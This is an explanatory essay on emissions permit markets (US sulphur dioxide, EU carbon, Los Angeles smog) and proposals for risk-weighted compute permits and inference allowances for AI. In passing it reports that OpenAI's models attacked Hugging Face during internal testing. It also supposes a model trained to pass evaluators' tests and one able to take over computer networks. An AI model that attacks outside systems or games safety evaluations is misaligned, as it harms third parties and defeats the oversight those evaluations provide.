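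If the difference is $60, the full trade saves $1,250 but adds $1,500 of damage. A trade of only ten units would save $800 and add $600 of damage, so some trading would still be worthwhile. But the firms would keep trading past ten units, because the steelworks would still pay $120 for a permit that the mill would sell for $60. A regulator could stop them at ten by charging the steelworks $60 for each permit it buys from the mill. It could also set a trading ratio, so that the steelworks needs more than one of the mill's permits to emit one more unit. Both remedies require a decent estimate of the damage at each site.

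Fowlie and Muller (2010), in *Designing markets for pollution when damages vary across sources*, observed that almost all existing and planned programmes let a permit cover a ton emitted anywhere in the region. This does little harm if the plants with high cleaning costs are in sparsely populated places, and trading would even help if it moved pollution away from people. It is harmful when the plants with the highest cleaning costs also do the most damage per ton, because those are the plants that buy permits.

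### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

The US Congress set up the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from fossil-fuel power stations to half their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 every unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal. Each unit received free permits according to how much fuel it had burned in the mid-1980s. Owners could trade permits across state lines and save unused ones for later years (banking), but could not borrow from future years. To comply, a plant could burn low-sulphur coal, install a scrubber (equipment that removes most of the sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas) or use extra permits.

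Economists expected large savings. Two forecasts for the phase that began in 2000 estimated savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion a year compared with a uniform standard. But the early results were poor. One study found that compliance in 1995 and 1996 cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform standard. Another found that marginal costs still differed between plants, so plants were not making all of the cheapest cuts.

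Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, studied 761 coal-fired units in 2002, when the programme was in full operation. Most of the units were too old to fall under the separate federal standards for new plants. For each unit, they estimated the cost of 36 ways of buying coal, each with and without a scrubber. They inferred costs they couldn't observe, such as the cost of adapting a boiler to western coal, from the choices plants had made. Then they simulated the same units under a uniform limit on emissions per unit of heat, set to produce the same total emissions.

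The uniform limit would have cost about $200 million more that year, in 1995 dollars. Trading saved about 20% of compliance costs, which is substantial but far below the forecasts. One reason is that the effective cap was looser than the forecasters had assumed, which left less to gain from trading. The 761 units emitted about 40% more than their permits for the year allowed and covered the difference with banked and purchased permits. Another reason is that some plants passed up the cheapest option. Fourteen units installed scrubbers after 1995 at a cost of between $247 and $1,702 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, when a permit for a ton cost about $160. Those decisions added $88 million to costs in 2002.

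Chan and colleagues regard the $200 million as a lower bound, mainly because a single-year study misses the value of banking. But they also assumed that no plant would have reduced its output under the uniform limit, which probably overstates the limit's cost.

According to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, much of the programme's cost-effectiveness was an unexpected result of earlier railway deregulation. Most low-sulphur coal comes from the western states, and cheaper transport let more distant power stations burn it. A low permit price therefore doesn't by itself show that trading worked, since a uniform standard would also have become cheaper to meet. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both policies with the same coal prices.

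The western coal also affected where the pollution went. Plants near the mines could cut their emissions cheaply, so they sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East, where cuts cost more. Many more people live in the East, and sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that can kill people who breathe them. This is the bad case described above, where cleaning costs and damage are high in the same places.

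Chan and colleagues measured the effect in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. In one comparison, health damage for the 761 older units was $170 million, or 0.18%, lower under the programme than it would have been under the uniform limit. But that comparison holds those units' emissions at about 7 million tons, although their permits for the year covered only 5 million. Permits bought from other plants, many of them in the West, covered two-thirds of the excess, and the comparison leaves out what would have happened if those plants had kept their permits.

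The researchers also compared actual emissions from every plant in the programme with a scenario in which each plant emitted only what its own permits allowed, including any it had banked and then used. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases. With trading, health damage was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher, and there were 386 more deaths. The size of the increase in damage depends on the value placed on a life and how deadly the particles are assumed to be. Under the researchers' alternative assumptions, the increase ranged from $750 million to $3.4 billion.

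Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million from the $2.1 billion and concluding that trading was a mistake, because the two sums cover different sets of plants. The sums also have different baselines. Holding every plant to its own permits would have forced much deeper cuts on the older units than the uniform limit did, and nobody has estimated what those cuts would have cost. The larger figure does show that one-for-one trading did not account for a big difference in damage between places. Congress had been thinking about acid rain, which harms soils, forests and lakes, and researchers established the scale of the health effects only later.

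### Greenhouse gases in the European Union

Carbon dioxide mostly avoids this problem because its warming effect doesn't depend on where a plant emits it. Trading can still worsen local air if a plant that buys carbon permits burns more coal and emits other pollutants.

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005. It covers electricity and heat generation, industrial manufacturing, shipping and part of aviation, which together produce about 40% of the EU's emissions, according to the European Commission (2025). The cap falls every year, with the aim of bringing covered emissions 62% below their 2005 level by 2030.

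At first, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, as Christoph recalled in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, and critics declared the experiment a failure. Suppose the mill and the steelworks have 100 permits between them when a recession reduces demand for paper and steel. Each plant now emits only 45 units without any effort, so together they need only 90 permits. A permit is then worth nothing, and neither plant has any reason to clean up. Trading can't fix this, because it only divides up the cuts that a cap requires, and this cap requires none. A regulator that sets a cap years ahead has to guess what firms would emit without it, and firms that want free permits have an incentive to encourage a high guess.

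EU regulators eventually tightened the cap, and permits became expensive again. In spring 2026, analysts at S&P Global expected them to average €68 to €72 per tonne over the next two quarters. Emissions from power stations and factories fell by 5.8% in 2024, to around 1,033 million tonnes, as Agence Europe reported in *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005* (2025). Emissions in the system fell by 1.3% in 2025 and are now about half their 2005 level, according to the European Commission.

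It is harder to say how much of the halving the permits caused. The European Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions under the EU Emissions Trading System* attributes the decline to carbon pricing together with fuel switching and other climate policies, including support for renewable energy. Emissions from the German factories in the system fell by 5.5% in 2025, which Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributed largely to the weak economy.

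Other climate policies also interact with the cap. If a subsidised wind farm replaces a coal plant, other firms can use the coal plant's permits. As long as all the permits eventually get used, total emissions stay at the cap, and the subsidy mainly lowers the permit price. The subsidy reduces total emissions only if the regulator then lowers the cap or withdraws permits. This makes it difficult to divide the credit between the policies. Comparing emissions in 2005 and 2025 can't separate their effects, so researchers need to compare plants in the market with similar plants outside it.

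### Smog in Los Angeles

In 1994 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area replaced more than 40 detailed rules with a permit market called RECLAIM (Regional Clean Air Incentives Market). It mainly covered nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The market began with 392 facilities, including refineries, power stations and glassworks, that accounted for over 65% of the region's nitrogen oxides from stationary sources. Similar plants elsewhere in California stayed under direct rules.

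Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011) used those plants as a comparison group in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* They matched each RECLAIM facility with the three plants in the same industry whose emissions had been closest to its own before the market began. All the plants were in counties that failed the federal smog standard. Between the early 1990s and 2004–05, annual emissions at the average RECLAIM facility fell by about 21 tons more than at its matches, or about 20% of what the average facility had emitted at the start.

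Production might have moved from RECLAIM plants to the plants they were compared with, which would make the market look more effective than it was. The researchers checked for this by leaving out comparison plants in the Los Angeles area, and then by using only firms with a single plant, which can't move work between sites. Neither check changed the estimate much. When they also matched plants on the income and racial make-up of their neighbourhoods, the estimated reduction was 18 tons, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero.

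Permit markets reduce pollution through the cap rather than through trading, since another plant can use any permit that one plant sells. The cap in RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market, fell by more than 70% in ten years, and by 2003 it had reached the level that the old rules had aimed for by 2010. The usual argument for trading is that it makes a tight cap cheap enough for industry to accept, and the Los Angeles result is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it.

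Meng and Thivierge looked for the cost saving separately. In an efficient market, the last ton of pollution is worth the same to every factory. They used each factory's revenue per ton emitted as a proxy for that value and measured how much the differences between factories narrowed once the cap began to bind. They estimated that RECLAIM improved the allocation of pollution among factories by 10 percentage points on average over six years. Their method doesn't require estimating a cost curve, but it depends on untestable assumptions about how factories produce.

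RECLAIM's early years resembled the EU's. Firms received more permits than they needed, partly to win their support, and the cap didn't bind until 1999. Unlike the Acid Rain Program, RECLAIM did not let firms bank permits for later use, since each permit was valid only for a particular twelve-month period. This kept the early surplus from weakening the cap later, but it also left the market without a reserve when one was needed.

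During California's electricity crisis in 2000, power stations in the Los Angeles area ran much harder than usual and emitted more than their permits covered, just as the cap was becoming tight. The price of permits for one ton of emissions rose from about $2,000 in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. Scrubbers and new burners take time to install, so in the short run plants could do little except buy permits or produce less electricity during a shortage.

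In May 2001 the regulator took fourteen power producers out of the market. They had to pay $15,000 for each ton above their allocation and install the best available pollution controls by the end of 2004. By 2002 the permit price had dropped back below $2,000, and the regulator began to worry that permits were too cheap to encourage investment in cleaner equipment. It later cut the total allocation for 2007 to 2011 by a further 20%, and the power producers returned to the market in 2007.

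How well the market performed in the crisis depends on whether one counts those producers. When they are excluded, emissions at RECLAIM plants fell by about 8 tons a year more than at similar plants between 1997–98 and 2001–02, but including them makes the difference in tons statistically indistinguishable from zero. The market probably kept working for most factories but not for the power stations, which were among its largest polluters.

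Critics also accused RECLAIM of letting plants in poor and minority neighbourhoods buy permits instead of cutting their pollution. Fowlie and colleagues found no evidence that the market's effect on emissions varied with the income or race of nearby residents. The few neighbourhoods that had more pollution than they would have had under direct rules were slightly richer and whiter than average. In a later study, *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, Mansur and Sheriff concluded that trading had benefited all demographic groups, although upper-income and white residents still had the better distribution of emissions.

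The regulator had divided the region into a coastal zone, where pollution was worse, and an inland zone. Coastal plants could buy permits only from other coastal plants, while inland plants could buy from either zone. This stopped trading from moving pollution towards the coast, but trading could still move it from one coastal neighbourhood to another.

### What a permit market needs

In all of these programmes, the regulator could measure the pollutant. American power stations have monitors that measure their emissions continuously, and RECLAIM's regulator recorded every permit and each plant's quarterly emissions. Without such records, a firm could save money by under-reporting, while honest firms paid for permits that their competitors did without. Credits for reductions outside the cap are much harder to check, because someone has to estimate what would have happened anyway. Christoph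 counts questionable offsets, which are credits of this kind, among the failings of carbon markets. RECLAIM originally accepted credits for reducing vehicle emissions, but firms rarely used them.

Trading also needs many buyers and sellers whose costs differ and who are free to act on the difference. Meng and Thivierge found no detectable gain in efficiency from the NOx Budget Program, a market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States. One possible explanation they suggested is that the market was added to existing direct rules, which may have continued to determine what plants did, whereas RECLAIM had replaced such rules. Another is that the market operated only in summer, which limited plants to measures they could switch on and off with the season.

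Large traders can distort a permit market even when it has hundreds of small traders. Fowlie and colleagues cite evidence that during the electricity crisis, some Los Angeles power producers paid more than the competitive price for permits in order to raise the price of electricity. A firm that does this isn't looking for the cheapest way to cut pollution, so the argument about equal marginal costs doesn't apply to it.

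One-for-one trading works best when the harm depends mainly on the total amount emitted. That is true of carbon dioxide but only partly true of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. For the latter two, regulators can compensate with zones or trading ratios. Zones leave every firm with fewer trading partners and may rule out some of the most profitable trades. Ratios keep the whole market open, but firms will dispute any ratio that makes their permits worth less.

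The penalty for emitting without a permit must be higher than the permit price, and firms must expect to pay it. Suppose the mill and the steelworks could pay a fine of $50 per unit instead of holding a permit. The mill would cut 50 units and the steelworks about 17, since any further cut would cost more than the fine. Emissions would fall by about 67 units instead of the 100 the government had asked for. RECLAIM's fee of $15,000 per ton for power producers was an eighth of the peak permit price. It worked as a tax, which made their costs predictable but removed the fixed limit on their emissions. (The choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity comes up again with allowances for running AI models.) In the EU, by contrast, compliance has been very high, according to the European Commission, including among shipping companies in their first cycle.

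Finally, someone has to be able to change the cap. Both the EU and Los Angeles issued too many permits at first, and the European market would have been worthless for years if nobody could have lowered the cap. But revision can also destroy a market, as happened with American sulphur permits. Once the health damage became clear, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed new rules in 2003 that would have cut emissions in the eastern states to 57% below the Acid Rain Program's level. Permit prices rose sharply. A court then rejected the new system because it considered the regional caps fundamentally flawed, and the agency had to design another. Schmalensee and Stavins blame the court decisions and the rules that followed for the market's collapse. Cutting emissions early to bank permits had been a reasonable investment for a power company under the original rules, but after the collapse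 companies had much less reason to invest that way again.

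## Risk-weighted tradable permits for training compute

No government has set up a permit market for AI training. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed one and compared it with carbon markets in an article the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. The article describes the parts of the system but does not specify the size of the cap, the formula for the risk weight or the scale of penalties, so the weights and permit prices in the examples here are invented.

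### How the proposal works

Christoph wants to regulate compute because cloud providers already track it by the hour for each chip and bill customers for it. Judging what a model can do is more subjective, so companies have more room to dispute the result.

The regulator would define high-stakes training runs using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would cap the total compute available for these runs in a given period, and developers would need permits, denominated in units of compute, to carry them out. Other runs would need no permit.

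The number of permits for a run would also depend on its risk weight. Independent evaluators would examine the developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse. The better the results, the fewer permits the developer would need for each unit of compute. Developers could trade permits with each other. Christoph expects the weights to make safety a financial matter rather than a public-relations claim, because a company could cut its permit costs by investing in evaluation and security.

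Auditors would check companies at random, and penalties would escalate. The aim is to make cheating cost more than complying, without monitoring every run in real time. Suppose a company saves $200 million by hiding a run that needs two permits at $100 million each. If auditors check one run in five and always recognise a hidden one, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make hiding the run unprofitable. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low, and even the EU's 3% of turnover would fall short for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

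Permit auctions would pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. Groups of countries could also accept each other's audits, so that developers would not have to repeat the same inspection. Christoph presents this as a way for middle powers and poorer countries to gain some influence over frontier AI without building it themselves.

Christoph prefers compute because anyone can count it, but the risk weights depend on the same sort of judgement about models and safeguards that he hoped to avoid. The weights can therefore separate dangerous training runs from harmless ones only as well as the evaluators can.

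### What the weight does to the cap

Suppose Alder and Birch each plan a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one permit covers 10²⁶ FLOP at a weight of one. Evaluators give Alder a weight of 0.8 and Birch 1.5.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | 4 units | 4 units |
| Risk weight | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 3.2 | 6 |
| Cost at $100 million per permit | $320 million | $600 million |

These would be large sums even for a frontier developer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that rate, the chips for each run would cost $280 million, so Alder would pay more for its permits than for its chips, and Birch more than twice as much.

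If the regulator issues ten permits, both runs can go ahead with 0.8 of a permit to spare. But ten permits allow 12.5 units of compute if every run has Alder's weight, and only 6.7 if every run has Birch's. The cap limits compute multiplied by assessed risk, so raw compute can nearly double without anyone breaking a rule. This is useful if the weights are right, because it lets safer companies train more, but any error in the weights also makes the cap wrong. If evaluators became more generous over time and cut every weight by a fifth, the same ten permits would allow 25% more compute, even though no model had become safer.

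Companies would have a strong motive to encourage that generosity. Lowering Alder's weight by 0.2 reduces its need by 0.8 of a permit, worth $80 million. The proposal relies on this incentive. If Alder can earn the lower weight with $30 million of real security work, it gains $50 million and everyone else is safer. But if it can earn the same reduction by spending $5 million on training its model to pass the evaluators' particular tests, it gains $75 million. Both reductions are worth the same in the permit market. An evaluator paid a few million dollars would be making decisions worth many times that to the developer, so developers shouldn't be allowed to choose or pay their own evaluators.

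The incentive also depends on the permit price. With a loose cap and permits at $5 million, the same change of 0.2 would save Alder only $4 million, and the $30 million of security work would no longer be worth doing. Early gluts of permits in the EU and Los Angeles delayed cuts in pollution, and a glut of compute permits would also remove the reward for safety work.

Timing is a further difficulty. A developer can estimate its compute before a run starts, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, but evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The first weight would have to come from the company's safeguards, its earlier models and the purpose of the run. Suppose Birch starts with a provisional weight of 1.2 and tests of the finished model raise it to 1.5. Birch now needs another 1.2 permits, at a cost of $120 million, and there may be none for sale. The regulator would then have to choose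 between forgiving the shortfall and forbidding the use of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could require a deposit of spare permits in advance, which would be safer, though that would tie up part of a small market. (How evaluators might build such a score is a question for "Measuring capability and safety on one scale".)

More expensive compute may also not be enough by itself to make developers more careful. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled companies that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat competitors, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. When the companies were alike, a higher compute price promoted safety only if performance scaled faster with inputs than safety did. Otherwise it made matters worse, because the companies cut back on safety too. The result is theoretical,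 and nobody knows which case describes the real industry. The result is a reason to prefer weighted permits to a plain price on compute, since the weight directly rewards safety work that evaluators can recognise.

### The precedent in banking

Christoph mentions in passing that bank regulators face the same trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed that banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The weight was 100% for a loan to an ordinary company, 50% for a home mortgage and zero for bonds issued by the governments of most rich countries. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans and $4 million for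 the same amount of mortgages.

These categories were simple to check and easy to exploit. A loan to a struggling company had the same weight as a loan to a financially sound one but earned more interest, so a bank could take on more risk without holding more capital. The weights could also be badly wrong. European banks could hold Greek government bonds at a weight of zero, and in 2012 Greece's debt restructuring cut the face value of those bonds by more than half.

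The Basel Committee's next set of rules, in 2004, let large banks estimate risks with their own models. This made the risk weights more detailed, but it also gave banks more scope to understate risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied loans by German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) and found that banks systematically understated risk under the new rules, and did so more when they had more to gain.

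Regulators added two backstops. One is a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital relative to a bank's total exposure, without risk weights. The other, agreed in 2017, stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Both could be adapted to compute. A second cap of, say, nine units of raw FLOP would stop generous weights from letting total compute rise to 12.5 units. If Birch's standard weight were 1.5, a floor of 72.5% would keep the weight from falling below about 1.09, whatever evidence the company provided.

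Errors in risk weights are easier to detect in banking than in frontier AI. Banks make many loans, and some fail every year, so researchers can compare predicted defaults with real ones. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so evaluators could rate a dangerous developer at 0.8 for years and discover the mistake only after a disaster. Bank capital also helps to pay for losses after a mistake, while used permits provide no money for this.

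Christoph concludes that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. The banking record only partially supports that claim, since regulators repeatedly had to put limits around the risk weights. For frontier AI, the realistic alternative to permits is existing mandates like Article 55, and a permit system would have to improve on them enough to justify a new market and a new corps of evaluators.

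### A market with very few traders

RECLAIM, the Los Angeles smog market, began with 392 facilities, while Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. In a market that small, one company can move the price of permits by deciding how many to buy or sell.

Robert Hahn set out the standard theory in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). His model has one large firm that can influence the permit price and many small firms that take the price as given. If the large firm starts with more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price high. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price low. Its market power does no harm only if it starts with exactly the number it would use in a competitive market, because then it doesn't trade.

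The first Alder and Birch example shows how much this can cost. In it, each company wanted five units, the government allowed six in total, and each unit a company gave up reduced its profit by more than the one before. Suppose that, without risk weights, Alder now receives five of the six permits and Birch receives one. The companies still lose the least profit in total if Alder uses two and Birch uses four, so Alder should sell three.

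| Permits Alder sells | Highest single price Birch will pay | Alder's revenue | Profit Alder gives up | Alder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $600 million | $50 million | $550 million |
| 2 | $450 million | $900 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $900 million | $300 million | $600 million |

If Alder has to charge one price for all the permits, it does best by selling two. Each company then trains with three units, and their combined loss is $600 million, as it was under the uniform mandate. Alder's market power thus eliminates the entire $150 million saving expected from trading. The regulator could avoid this by giving Alder two permits and Birch four at the start, but it would have to know both companies' costs.

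With only two companies in the market, Alder and Birch might negotiate a separate price for the third permit, anywhere between $150 million and $300 million, but rivalry could prevent the sale. If Alder expects a stronger Birch model to take $200 million of its business, it won't sell for less than $350 million, which is more than Birch will pay. In most pollution markets, buyer and seller don't compete much. A power station in Ohio loses nothing when a distant one burns more coal. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, so Alder may gain more by keeping a permit unused than by selling it.

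A regulator could discourage hoarding by making permits expire after a year or by limiting how many one company may hold. Expiry would prevent companies from building up a reserve, which RECLAIM lacked when demand jumped in 2000. But unlimited banking would be more dangerous for compute than for sulphur, because a company that saved three permits a year for four years could use all twelve on one enormous training run.

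How the government first distributes the permits affects new companies. Free permits based on past compute would give today's leaders an asset worth $1 billion in the ten-permit example, while a new entrant would have to buy from its competitors. Companies that expected such a rule would also have a reason to train more now to claim a larger share later. An auction avoids both problems and raises the money that Christoph's plans for other countries depend on. It still favours cash-rich companies, and a few large bidders could agree to keep the price down. Reserving some permits for entrants would help, but it would take them from companies that might put them to better use.

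### One large run or several smaller ones

A total cap suits carbon dioxide because the harm depends on total emissions, and some AI risks may work the same way. If every frontier run carries a small independent chance of an accident, a country with ten such runs faces roughly ten times the risk of a country with one. But the danger may come from a single model that crosses a capability threshold, in which case the distribution of compute matters more than the total.

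Suppose a model trained with more than six units of compute can take over large computer networks. If Alder and Birch each hold five permits, all at a weight of one, each can make a run of five units, and neither model will have this ability. If Birch buys three of Alder's permits, it can make a run of eight units and produce a model that does, even though total compute hasn't changed. Birch would probably buy the permits because a larger model was worth more to it, so the market would tend to produce this dangerous distribution when capability was most valuable.

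One answer is to limit the size of each system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. A government could combine this limit with a total cap. It could also make the weight, the number of permits needed per unit of compute, rise with the size of the run. If each unit beyond the fifth needed three permits, a run of eight units would need 5 + 9 = 14, more than the whole country has. A company could then buy permits but could not use them for the largest runs.

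*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes compute licences for deployed AI agents, with a market-like way for affected people to influence them. It excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from this scheme, arguing that a market is inappropriate there and that an externally set safety ceiling must take priority. The same argument applies to training permits. Trading can minimise the cost of staying within a limit when some harm is acceptable, but a company shouldn't be able to buy permission to exceed a limit meant to prevent the harm altogether.

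The opposite problem arises when companies divide their work to avoid needing permits. If the threshold for a high-stakes run is 10²⁶ FLOP, a company might make several runs just below it and combine the results. Christoph lists this among the hard design problems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, cites earlier work on how developers could keep a frontier model under a training threshold. They could fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components, expand a model they had already trained, or spend more compute on running it.

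A regulator could close some of these gaps by adding up all the compute a company uses for training in a year, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to regulate whole companies. But inspectors would need to distinguish training from the company's other uses of its chips, and the permits would also cover thousands of small experiments that pose little danger. Counting by company would catch runs split within one company, but two firms under a common owner, or a firm and its foreign partner, could still divide a run between them.

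### Is there a standard unit?

If a permit is worth $100 million, the compute it covers needs a precise definition. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. They weren't very worried, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so small differences in method would hardly affect which models crossed a threshold. That is reasonable when a threshold only triggers requirements, but with permits every percentage point costs money. If two defensible methods gave results 10% apart for Birch's run, the difference would be 0.6 of a permit, or $60 million.

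Chips don't do a fixed amount of useful work per hour. Heim and Koessler calculated that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of them would take a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. In a real training run, chips spend time waiting for data from each other, so they perform fewer operations in the same time. The regulator could count chip-hours, which are easier to verify, or operations, which are closer to what it wants to limit. It would also have to decide whether a low-precision operation counts as much as a more exact one.

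Financial traders have also been looking for a standard unit of compute. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, argued that the next stage of AI would need compute to become a tradable commodity, and compared this to the role of oil futures and spectrum auctions in other industries. Traders can only write futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date, if they agree on what they are trading. The newsletter *Could Compute Become a Commodity?* suggested defining a standard by class of chip, region and level of reliability. It noted that electricity had also looked unsuited to trading before regional markets developed from the mid-1990s.

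The compute futures of 2026 are an early sign that a commercial unit of compute may be emerging. They would help a permit market a little, for example by giving companies a public price to help them value permits. But traders need to know only what it costs to rent a chip. A customer training a frontier model and one translating brochures could buy the same contract, although a regulator would want to treat them quite differently.

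### How compute drifts away from capability

Heim and Koessler described three links between training compute and risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link can fail. For example, some abilities appear suddenly while error falls smoothly, and the risk from an ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommended using it only as a first filter, then testing the model to decide which safeguards to require. A permit system would rely on compute more heavily, because it would put a price on every unit above the threshold, and the risk weight would have to correct for everything the FLOP count missed.

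Algorithms become more efficient each year, so a constant compute cap allows more capable models over time. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the cap each year by the annual gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the cap has to shrink by two-thirds annually, or by 83% if it falls sixfold.

| | Cap if efficiency triples each year | Cap if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
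|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 units | 10 units |
| After one year | 3.3 units | 1.7 units |
| After two years | 1.1 units | 0.28 units |
| After three years | 0.37 units | 0.05 units |

At the faster rate, the whole country's allowance after three years would be below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for a single model. By comparison, the EU's carbon market is meant to cut emissions by 62% over 25 years. The regulator would face great pressure to loosen a compute cap that fell by more than 62% every year, and companies would hardly know what a saved permit was worth.

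Estimates of the real rate vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Its range for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. To offset these gains, the cap would have to fall by 81% a year at the fastest rate and 45% at the slowest. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. A sixfold gain is above Ho and colleagues' range, but they measured how well models predict text, which misses much of what developers have since gained from further training on reasoning and other tasks.

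An error in the rate compounds quickly. If the regulator assumes a threefold annual gain but the actual gain is sixfold, then after two years the 1.1 units it allows will do as much as 40 units did at the start, four times what it intended. It could avoid this by testing each year how much compute a fixed capability requires and adjusting the cap accordingly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommended a mechanism for updating compute thresholds, and a permit cap needs one even more. But unexpected revisions can disrupt the value of permits, as they did in the American sulphur market. Publishing the adjustment formula in advance would at least let companies anticipate reductions.

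A government that only wants to slow AI down could shrink the cap more gently or hold it flat. Suppose that without a cap, the compute in frontier runs would keep growing fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute would grow twelvefold. Under a flat cap, it would still grow threefold a year. Cheaper chips wouldn't loosen the cap, because it counts operations instead of dollars. Heim and Koessler gave reasons for raising a compute threshold over time, such as evidence that the models it covers are less dangerous than expected.

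Changes in how developers use compute make the efficiency rate harder to measure. Most gains once came from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around this stage would fit badly as companies turned to other methods. He worried that a ceiling on pre-training would let more companies catch up with the leaders. A permit market would then have more of the traders it needs, but inspectors would have to watch more companies.

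Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, is one of those methods. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also reported that improvements made after pre-training could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. A permit that covered only pre-training would now miss a large part of training, so the EU's broader definition would be a better basis.

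Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from examples generated by a larger one, creates a different gap. Suppose Alder trains a teacher model with four units and then a nearly equal student with 0.1. If the teacher had permits, the student does little to undermine the cap. If Alder instead uses a foreign company's teacher, it gets much of the benefit of a large run but pays only for a tiny one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a related technique, in which a model learns from its own output with feedback on each word fragment, matched the reasoning gains of reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times less compute. Those figures cover only one part of training, so they don't imply the same savings for an entire frontier model, but they show how uneven the gains can be. A single annual correction to the cap would be too strict for companies that lacked the technique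 and too loose for those that had it.

Developers can also get more out of a trained model by using more compute for inference, either letting it reason for longer or having it attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes inference compute as roughly interchangeable with training compute for hard reasoning tasks. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a model that is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses heavy inference to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. At a weight of one, this would reduce the company's permit bill from $100 million to $1 million. The company would pay more for every answer, which might be ruinous for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the extra cost could easily be worth it for a few thousand copies working on the company's own research or looking for security holes.

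## Allowances for running models, token taxes and compulsory insurance

Training permits don't limit how much a company runs its models afterwards. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) estimated that OpenAI needs around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer its users' questions, close to what it takes to train a leading model. They proposed tradable allowances for this inference. They wanted to save electricity and help universities and smaller companies compete, not to prevent catastrophes. They left training out because they feared that capping it would damage research.

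The scheme covers only inference for customers. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so it would not have needed allowances for that computing.

### How the allowances would work

Each year the government would give every large AI company free allowances, according to this formula:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor, or A = O × B × C

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses for inference, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is the electricity an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally one, but the government could raise it for a company that uses clean power or lower it for one that broke the rules last year. The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay for them.

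Suppose two companies each run 100 units of inference and the benchmark is one unit of electricity per unit of inference. Both receive 100 allowances. If the first company needs 0.8 units of electricity per unit of inference, it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. If the second needs 1.25, it must buy 25 allowances or cut its inference to 80 units.

Bornstein and Bedi argued that this would provably reduce computing and could even leave companies better off. In their model, a company's utility is

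−x^(−k) − ax + by

Here x is the compute the company uses. The first term stands for the model's errors, which shrink as x grows, and k determines how quickly. Each unit of compute costs a. The company sells allowances for y units at a price of b per unit, and y is negative if it buys. Its use and sales together can't exceed its allowance.

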